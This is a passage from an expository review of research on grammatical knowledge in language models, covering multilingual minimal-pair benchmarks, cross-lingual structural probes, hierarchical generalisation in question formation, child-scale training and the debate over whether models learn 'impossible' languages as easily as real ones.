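The second step keeps the test from penalising a model for correct grammar. In the Dutch treebanks, when a plural subject comes before its verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time. In Turkish the figure is 16.1%, because plural marking on the verb is optional, so a singular verb there is not an error. Jumelet and colleagues therefore dropped any kind of agreement for which the figure was significantly below 90%.

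Of the 42 multilingual models tested, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did best, both averaging 90.2%. Accuracy depended strongly on how much text in a language is on the web. Llama-3 70B scored 97.8% on the most common tenth of the languages and 81.1% on the least common 60%. Accuracy also rose with model size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 averaged 86.9%, and the 70-billion version was significantly better in 48 languages and significantly worse in none. The extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant lowered accuracy by about three points.

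Small models trained on a single language did better than these large ones. The Goldfish models have 125 million parameters each, and each was trained on at most one gigabyte of text. On the 70 languages they cover, they averaged 93.8%, while Llama-3 70B, which is 560 times as large, averaged 92.6%. So any grammar the large model shares between languages doesn't make up for having seen little text in a particular one.

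This is only weak evidence against a shared grammar, because a model could have the right rule for a rare language but lack the word forms. To inflect a verb correctly, a model must also have learned which form is singular and which is plural, and Wei and colleagues found that BERT needs at least ten or so examples of a verb to learn this. The models also made more errors when the correct form was split into more pieces than the incorrect one.

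### What agreement leaves out

MultiBLiMP tests only agreement, and most of its languages are Indo-European. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes MultiBLiMP as fairly simple. Mandarin verbs don't agree with their subjects, so Mandarin needs separate tests. SLING, a 2022 test set by Yixiao Song and colleagues, covers nine areas of Mandarin grammar, including aspect, relative clauses and the classifiers that go between a number and a noun. *RuBLiMP* (2024) makes its Russian pairs by altering sentences from real text, and screens out sentences that models may have seen in training.

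Scores on such sets can be much lower. On a Japanese set taken from linguistics articles, models scored as low as 17% on dependencies between distant words. In *BLiMPPI*, six models averaged 87.5% on Greek polarity items, compared with 98.6% on Greek agreement in MultiBLiMP. For Icelandic, the averages were 66.7% on polarity items and 86.4% on agreement, though the polarity average is based on only 47 pairs.

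Ukrainian is the most extreme case. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models of up to 12 billion parameters on 1,444 sentence pairs. The models averaged 95.1% on subject-verb agreement but 15.3% on the vocative, the form of a name used to address someone. Standard Ukrainian requires "Olezhe, come in", but most models gave a much higher probability to "Oleh, come in". Vocative forms tend to have slightly more tokens, which lowers a sentence's probability, but correcting for length raised the vocative average only to 32.3%.

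Further training on Ukrainian text raised one 12-billion-parameter model's vocative score from 26.7% to 56.0%, while its agreement score stayed at 100%. Russian normally uses the ordinary form of a name for address, so transfer from Russian might explain part of the difficulty with vocatives, but the study did not test this. It also scored models against the official standard, which people do not always follow when they write.

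Babarytskyi and colleagues also asked each model directly which sentence in a pair was correct, once in each order. Ten models almost always answered with the same letter, regardless of which sentence it labelled. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 84.6% by this method, yet it chose the same sentence both times in only 19% of pairs. Only four models, all trained to follow instructions, were consistent on more than 60% of pairs. For three of these, accuracy did not differ significantly between asking directly and comparing probabilities.

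### One map for eleven languages

A model could score well in many languages by learning a separate set of rules for each. To find out whether it uses the same structure for different languages, researchers have to compare its vectors for those languages.

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) trained structural probes on Universal Dependencies trees in eleven languages. If multilingual BERT encodes trees in the same directions for every language, a probe trained on one language should also recover trees in another. One baseline linked each word to the next, and the other probed a copy of the model with random weights above its word vectors. The table gives UUAS for three of the languages and the average across all eleven.

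| Probe trained on | Spanish | English | Chinese | Average | Average distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe, each word linked to the next | 44.6% | 41.5% | 44.2% | 47.9% | 0.55 |
| Random network | 55.3% | 57.4% | 41.1% | 52.9% | 0.65 |
| The best single other language | 75.8% | 65.4% | 51.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| The ten other languages | 75.5% | 68.9% | 51.3% | 70.4% | 0.79 |
| All eleven languages | 77.6% | 75.9% | 57.8% | 74.1% | 0.80 |
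| The tested language | 79.4% | 80.1% | 66.3% | 76.8% | 0.82 |

A linear probe that had never trained on the tested language improved on the stronger baseline by about 70% as much, on average, as a probe trained on that language.

Transfer between individual languages was less reliable. Of the 110 ways to train a probe on one of the languages and test it on another, 22 gave a UUAS below the stronger baseline. More than half of these failures came from probes trained on Arabic or Chinese. Only eight combinations fell below the baseline on the distance correlation, and all of them involved Chinese.

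Chi and colleagues also compared the probes for pairs of languages by measuring the angle between the parts of the vector space they use. The angle is 0° if the two parts are the same and 90° if they don't overlap. The averages ranged from 54° for French and Spanish to 62° for Czech and Chinese, so the parts overlap but are not the same. Probes transferred better between languages with smaller angles.

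### Grammatical relations without labels

The probe is trained only on distances, but its map also contains some information about the type of each link. For every link, Chi and colleagues computed the difference between the mapped vectors of the head and the dependent, B(h_head − h_dependent). Training pushes the length of this difference towards 1 but does not constrain its direction.

They plotted 100,000 of these differences in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The points formed clusters that largely matched Universal Dependencies relation labels, and links of the same type from different languages usually fell in the same cluster. With the random network, many clusters instead formed around particular words, such as English "for" or French "pour".

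The clusters departed from the labels in several places:

| Links | Universal Dependencies | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives before and after their noun | One label | Two clusters |
| Articles, possessives and demonstratives | One label | Separate clusters, with another for definite articles that begin a sentence |
| "Not" and other adverbs | One label | A separate cluster for negation |
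| Direct and indirect objects | Two labels | One cluster |
| "Who" in "the man who is hungry" and "that" in "I know that she saw me" | Two labels | One cluster |
| Phrases like "in the morning" | Their own label | Mostly with subjects near the start of a sentence, otherwise with objects |

Linguists would recognise some of these distinctions, such as definite versus indefinite articles. Others follow word order, which suggests that the directions are not purely grammatical.

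The probe never saw the labels, so it can't have memorised them. But the evidence that the clusters match the labels is a plot, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how close the match is. t-SNE can also make clusters look clearer than they are, and a simpler way of plotting the same differences showed no clear pattern. As with the polar probe, the words' parts of speech may account for some of the match.

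### Transfer through meaning

Structural probes rely partly on meaning, which could help them transfer between languages. Chi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Steven Cao and colleagues, who found that multilingual BERT gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings in different languages. A probe that learned from English that dogs tend to be subjects and bones tend to be objects might apply this to Spanish, even if the model represented the two languages' grammar differently.

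The meaningless treebanks of Arps and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this explains much. Their sentences are in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, and each language has its own rules to keep the grammar intact, such as changing "an" to "a" when the next word requires it. Annotators judged 73% of the German sentences and 87% of the French ones grammatical. With the older method of Gulordava and colleagues, the figures were 10% for German and zero for French.

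With multilingual BERT, the probe's accuracy on these sentences fell even less for naming the type of link than for finding heads. Accuracy at naming the type of link fell by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points in four of the languages and by 5.5 in Arabic. However, Arps and colleagues tested each probe on the language it was trained on. Training a probe on one language and testing it on meaningless sentences in another would be a more direct check.

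### Shared features for number, gender and tense

Besides parse trees, grammar includes properties such as number, gender and tense. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared representations of such properties in 23 languages. They used the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23, which was designed for those 23 languages.

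They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, each vᵢ is a direction called a feature, and fᵢ is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features in any one vector. They then trained a probe for each property in each language and identified the 32 features that most influenced its predictions.

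For some properties, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The overlap was about the same in both models, so shared features seem to develop even without balanced training text.

When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of Llama-3's probes fell to 61%, near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. The probes therefore depend on shared features, but the model itself may not. The autoencoders were also trained mostly on English text, so they may be better at finding features that English uses than features specific to other languages.

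To test the model's own output, the researchers changed the strength of a single feature while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and seldom affected the other properties. For some properties, one feature was not enough. The researchers often had to set the strength far above its normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on the probes had little effect on the translations.

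These interventions are good evidence that models use some of the same features in several languages. But number and tense have meanings as well as grammatical roles, so a feature for "more than one" would help with translation even if the model used different rules for agreement in each language.

### A common code or similar languages

A probe trained on one language may work on another because the model represents grammar similarly in both. For example, subjects of Russian and Spanish verbs may have similar vectors. The probe may also work because the two languages share words or have similar word order.

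Multilingual BERT uses the same word pieces for every language, so shared vocabulary could plausibly explain similarities between its vectors for different languages. Chi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jasdeep Singh and colleagues that attributed much of this similarity to shared pieces, and a 2020 study by Karthikeyan K and colleagues that found strong transfer between languages with no shared pieces.

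In Chi and colleagues' results, a probe trained on Arabic recovered only 51.7% of the links in Persian, slightly below the baseline, even though the two languages share a script and many words. A probe trained on Czech, which shares little vocabulary with Persian, recovered 61.3%. The Czech probe also did better on Arabic than a probe trained on Persian, with 68.6% against 64.0%. Differences between the treebanks may account for part of this, but shared vocabulary isn't enough for transfer.

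To test the role of word order, Chi and colleagues used French, where some adjectives come before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages that put adjectives first found 84.3% of the links for French adjectives before the noun and 86.2% for those after it. Probes trained on languages with the opposite order found 86.6% and 88.1%. So a probe can handle an order it wasn't trained on. This is a fairly easy test, though, because adjectives are usually next to their nouns, and a probe that favours short links would find them on either side. The results for Chinese remain hard to interpret because it differs from most of the other languages in script, inflection and word order at once.

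Structural priming offers evidence from a model's predictions instead of from probes. People use the structure of "The cook gives a hat to the boxer" more often after reading another sentence with that structure than after reading one like "The cook gives the boxer a hat". *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models* (2023) points out that testing for priming shows an effect on a model's output without access to its vectors. In *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), nearly every model tested gave English sentences with the first structure a higher probability after a Dutch sentence with that structure than after one with the second. *Beetle* (2026) found priming from Dutch to English in bilingual models trained on much less text. Dutch and English order these phrases in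 the same way, so either a shared structure or a shared sequence of word types could explain the effect.

A gender feature that works in both French and Hebrew is hard to explain by vocabulary or word order. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found similar mechanisms for agreement in English and Spanish. The best explanation of the combined results is that models use a code that is partly shared across languages, along with much that is specific to each language. How much is shared depends on the model. Li and Kim's direction for grammaticality transferred from English to other languages almost fully in two Llama models but much less in Qwen3-4B.

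## What it would mean for a model to have learned grammar

People mean at least three things when they say that a language model knows grammar, and each calls for different evidence:

- **Telling good sentences from bad ones.** Minimal pairs can establish this if they cover a wide enough range of constructions and words.
- **Having a hierarchical code that extends to new cases.** The model has to represent sentences as phrases inside phrases and apply rules about that structure where it has seen no examples. Showing this takes causal interventions as well as probes, and tests in which a rule about word order would give a different answer.
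- **Having a grammar in the generative linguist's sense.** In the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded, a grammar is a system in the speaker's mind that generates the sentences of a language. A theory of it should also explain how children acquire it from limited speech, and why people could never acquire certain conceivable languages. A model would need to learn from similar data and have similar limits.

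The generative standard applies to the learner as well as to what it has learned. A model that acquired perfect English would still fail this standard if it could have acquired an impossible language just as easily.

### What 337 articles report

The systematic review by Graichen and colleagues covers 337 articles on syntax in transformers, published up to July 2025. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Of 140 studies of internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge.

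These percentages are based on the conclusions researchers drew from their own experiments, so a weak probe counts as much as a careful one. The reviewers say publication bias may partly explain the high rate for probes, since journals and conferences tend to favour positive results. Only 19% of the studies used interventions, and 69% of the articles tested English alone.

Results from studies of model behaviour are more mixed. Outside the standard benchmarks, the review collected 1,557 accuracy scores in 113 languages. Scores were above average for parts of speech and agreement, and below average for negation and polarity items, argument structure and hierarchical structure. Models generally do better on formal phenomena than on those that border on meaning, though the low score for hierarchical structure is a slight exception. Accuracy also rose by about 7 percentage points with each step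 up a scale of digital support for languages.

Probing studies, by contrast, report success about as often for the phenomena that models handle badly as for the ones they handle well. Graichen and colleagues take this as further support for Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that a successful probe does not reliably measure how good a model's syntax is.

The review provides strong evidence that transformers can tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones for formal phenomena such as agreement. The evidence that they represent sentences hierarchically is weaker, because most of the studies did not test whether the model uses such a representation or extends it to new cases.

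### Two rules that fit the same examples

English turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so "The chef will help the waiter" becomes "Will the chef help the waiter?" A learner who hears only simple examples could infer either a hierarchical rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, or a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

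| Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| The chef will help the waiter who can sing | Will the chef help the waiter who can sing? | Will the chef help the waiter who can sing? |
| The chef who can sing will help the waiter | Will the chef who can sing help the waiter? | Can the chef who sing will help the waiter? |

In the second statement, "can" comes first but belongs to "sing", inside the relative clause, while "will" belongs to "help", the root of the dependency tree. Chomsky argued that children must have an innate preference for rules about structure, because they all learn the hierarchical rule despite rarely hearing questions like the one in the second row. This is the best-known example of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Some researchers dispute that such questions are rare.

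In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) turned the example into a test for neural networks. They trained small networks on artificial English with a vocabulary of 75 words. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The training data also included statements with a relative clause on the subject, but the networks only had to copy them. At test time, the networks had to turn such statements into questions, and the first word of the answer showed which rule they had followed.

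Of the eight types of word-by-word network that learned the basic task, six preferred the linear rule. One LSTM put the main verb's auxiliary first in 5% of the test questions, while a similar network called a GRU did so in 78%. In a second task, the networks had to put sentences like "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. Every word-by-word network, including the GRU, made the verb agree with the nearest noun, which showed that the GRU had no general preference for hierarchy.

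The only network that followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks received the correct parse of every sentence and combined the words in the order given by the parse. It scored 99% on questions and 94% on verbs. With incorrect trees, its scores fell to 5% and 7%. It could also learn the linear rule if the training data clearly required it, so the trees biased it toward the hierarchical rule without preventing it from learning the linear one.

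These results suggested that a network prefers hierarchical rules only if someone builds parse trees into it. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) extended the negative result to transformers. It also noted that models like BERT have seen so much text that the trees structural probes find in their vectors may reflect patterns in that text, not a preference for hierarchy. In *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022), transformers pretrained on ordinary text learned hierarchical rules from ambiguous examples, while those without pretraining used the linear rule. Ordinary text can therefore teach the preference, although one pretrained model got only 59% of English questions right.

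Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found that the training objective matters too. Earlier studies had mostly trained networks only to produce the answer. Ahuja and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with five objectives. Only ordinary language modelling, in which the model predicts every word in turn, including the words of the original statement, led to high accuracy on all five tasks. Accuracy on English questions averaged about 75% over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. A GRU trained this way also learned the hierarchical rule for questions, so McCoy and colleagues' negative result for questions was probably due to the objective.

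Ahuja and colleagues then looked for the two rules inside a transformer. Partway through training, one model was right on only 30% of the new questions. By switching off some of its attention heads, they found a smaller network inside it that was right every time. Switching off different heads left a network that always followed the linear rule. Both networks remained for the rest of training, even as the full model came to favour the hierarchical rule. The linear network didn't form when the training data included 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule could explain. A model that learns from ambiguous data can therefore contain both rules at once, so there may be no single answer to which rule it has learned.

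### Why predicting every word might favour hierarchy

Moving the first auxiliary looks like the simpler rule, but a language model has to account for the whole sentence. A hierarchical grammar can describe a noun phrase once and reuse it as subject or object, while a linear grammar may have to describe it again in each position. Ahuja and colleagues compared the two for subject-verb agreement using Bayes' rule:

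P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) · P(G)

Here G is a grammar and D is the training data. P(D | G) measures how well the grammar fits the data, and P(G) is higher for simpler grammars. In logarithms the two terms add up:

| Grammar | Number of rules | log P(G) | log P(D given G) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 38 | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| Linear | 63 | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |

The linear grammar fits the data slightly better, but it is so much more complex that the hierarchical grammar scores better overall. Transformers trained on this data, which had 120 sentence types, also learned the hierarchical rule. With only 12 types, a cruder grammar in which any kind of word can follow any other scored best overall, and the transformers showed no preference between the hierarchical and linear rules. The match between theory and behaviour is encouraging, but it rests on two sets of artificial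 sentences.

This is fairly good evidence that a network without built-in trees can come to favor hierarchical rules. But unlike children, the transformers in the question task were trained on 50,000 examples of the task, half their training examples, and went through the data 24 times.

### Learning from as much language as a child hears

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process syntax much as adults do. Llama-3 70B learned from over 15 trillion tokens, roughly 300,000 times as much. Sceptics conclude that models lack something that lets children learn quickly, such as innate knowledge of what a grammar can look like. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) accepts that models lack such knowledge and proposes to supply it by first training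 a model on many invented languages.

The BabyLM challenge tests how much a model can learn from less text. Bazin and colleagues compared its winning entries and related models. The best, GPT-BERT from the 2024 round, scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with 88.6% for people. Most of what these models learn about BLiMP's constructions therefore comes from the first 10 million words.

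They do much worse on the constructions used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. A GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on minimal pairs of this kind. It was hardly better than chance on question formation, and training on 50 million words did not help. Bazin and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Nur Lan and colleagues, who tested models trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children. The models were barely above chance on parasitic gaps, in which one question word belongs in two places, as in "Which report did you file without reading?"

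Comparing models with children is unfair in both directions. Models can go through the same text ten times, and much of it is not speech. Only about 10% of GPT-BERT's training data was speech to children. But children also hear intonation, see what people are talking about and get responses. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from child-directed conversation or Wikipedia, so the source of the words seems to matter less than one might expect.

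Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models neither refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus nor prove that children need an innate grammar. That seems right, because a model's failure might be due to its design or its lack of experience beyond text, so only a success would settle whether learning without a built-in grammar is possible.

### Can a model trained on strings learn a grammar?

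Some researchers think language models have already changed linguistics. Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that they can serve as comprehensive theories of language and that they challenge the generative approach. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald took a more moderate position in 2025, and then replied to 25 commentaries on it. In the reply, Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, say that models do not replace linguistic theories but do tell us something about language. They set out what they see as the sceptics' usual argument:

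1. Language is a system that generates sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models are statistical models trained on strings of words.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of strings are not enough to characterise such a system.
4. Therefore language models do not model language in this sense.

Simple models that count short sequences of words failed on Chomsky's examples. Futrell and Mahowald argue that later models, which also learn from strings, need not be limited to representing strings. Children learn from sounds, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. A probabilistic model can also be hierarchical, since the rules of a grammar can have probabilities.

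This reply convincingly answers anyone who says that models can't, in principle, have a hierarchical code. Whether they do have one is an empirical question, and Futrell and Mahowald cite probes and causal interventions as evidence. They concede that models' parses can be wrong and that models don't always generalise as people seem to.

*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) reports a different objection, which Danny Fox and Roni Katzir made in 2024. They argued that models fail to respect two elementary distinctions. One is between correct and likely sentences. The other is between competence, which is what speakers know, and performance, which is what they manage to say or understand. For example, people lose track of sentences with several nested clauses, but linguists usually blame memory rather than conclude that the sentences are ungrammatical.

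Li and Kim's direction for grammaticality has since provided good evidence that models can make the first distinction. The second is harder to test because researchers have not agreed on which part of a transformer would count as its competence.

### Languages that people supposedly can't learn

Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made the best-known argument against models as theories of language in a 2023 newspaper article. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, quote it at length and defend it. Its steps are roughly these:

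1. People can learn only certain kinds of language, because they have an innate universal grammar.
2. A theory of human language has to explain this limit.
3. Language models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility".
4. Therefore language models cannot explain human language.

*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) points out that this is an unusual way to compare models with people, because the model also has to fail to learn what people can't learn.

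The third step is the easiest to test. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on about 100 million words of English and on altered versions of the same text. In some versions, they shuffled or reversed the words. In others, they took the singular or plural ending off each verb and put a marker for it exactly four words later. This rule depends on counting, and linguists say no human language has it.

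The measure of learning was perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. Lower values mean better predictions. English had the lowest perplexity after the early steps of training. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by versions with a different fixed order for each sentence length. The reversed and counting languages had perplexities close to English's.

Kallini and colleagues also ran causal interventions on the models that learned the counting rules. These models carried the subject's number to the position just before the marker. The model trained on the English-like version did the same, but learned to do so sooner. So GPT-2 used much the same mechanism for a natural rule and an unnatural one. They also probed all the models for phrase structure and found minimal differences between them. If a probe scores about the same on a model trained on English and on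 models trained on scrambled English, its score is poor evidence that a model has learned a human kind of grammar.

Bowers and Mitchell object that the hardest languages would be hard for any learner, since a random shuffle has no order to learn and a different order for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. They think it matters more that models learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered version was harder than English. Both claims are accurate, and the dispute is about how much harder the altered versions must be for the argument to hold.

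### Other languages and larger models

Later studies disagree about whether the gap is reliable. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on 12 languages and on shuffled and reversed versions of each. Every language was easier to learn than its own altered versions, except that Italian was no easier than Italian with each pair of neighbouring tokens swapped. But the possible languages were not all easier than the impossible ones, since Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder than English shuffled in groups of three.

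Ziv and colleagues compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language was easier for GPT-2 to learn in 28 of 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance. In seven of the nine languages, GPT-2 did not learn the normal order more easily than a complete reversal. Their study split text into tokens differently from earlier work and used different training settings, which they acknowledge might explain the conflicting results. They argue that a good measure of how learnable a language is shouldn't depend on such choices. That criticism is fair for the small gaps between real and altered languages, but less so for the large gaps seen with random shuffles.

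*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for each altered language than for its unaltered counterpart. The examples are versions of "He cleans his very messy bookshelf". R marks the start of a reversal, and S marks the singular.

| Alteration | Example | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
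|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random order for each sentence | very He bookshelf his cleans messy | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed order for each sentence length | messy his He bookshelf very cleans | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Every other word first, then the rest | He his messy cleans very bookshelf | 30.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Marker four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
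| Reversal from a random point | He cleans his R bookshelf messy very | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models master impossible languages because they rely more on meaning and less on syntax. The gaps for counting and reversal do nearly vanish, which supports the sceptics. But size may not be the main reason. The Qwen models had already learned from 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text before they saw the altered languages. For the counting rule, the gap shrinks mostly between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, and making Qwen 28 times larger shrinks it only a little more. The experiment therefore shows that a model that already knows English can adapt to a strange version of it, but it is weaker evidence about what a new learner would find easy.

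### Hard limits and soft preferences

The first step of the sceptics' argument is also open to question. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Ziv and colleagues cite it as evidence that people process impossible languages with different parts of the brain. If both readings are right, an "impossible" language is one that people learn differently, not one they can't learn. The relevant test would then be whether a model uses a different mechanism for impossible languages, and in Kallini and colleagues' interventions GPT-2 did not.

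Futrell and Mahowald also question the second step. They think a model can be informative without sharing every human limit, because its successes and failures show which preferences help a learner. These may be soft preferences from several sources rather than strict limits on possible grammars, and some may be innate in people. One candidate is information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 favours languages with this property.

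A preference for short distances between related words would explain much of the pattern in the results. Shuffling a whole sentence separates related words, which makes prediction hard, while reversing it keeps the distances between words the same. But a learner could have this preference without preferring hierarchy. Reversal is a poor test of whether a learner needs phrases, because it leaves them intact. The counting rules are a better test because they ignore phrases, and GPT-2 learned them with only modest difficulty.

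*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to give a model a stronger preference for language-like structure before training it on ordinary text. All the models in the study, including those without this preparation, did better on natural language than on the impossible versions. A model therefore doesn't need a built-in grammar to prefer natural language over some impossible alternatives. The sceptics' claim that models have no such preference is too strong, but nobody has yet shown that a model's preferences match the limits that universal grammar is supposed to explain.
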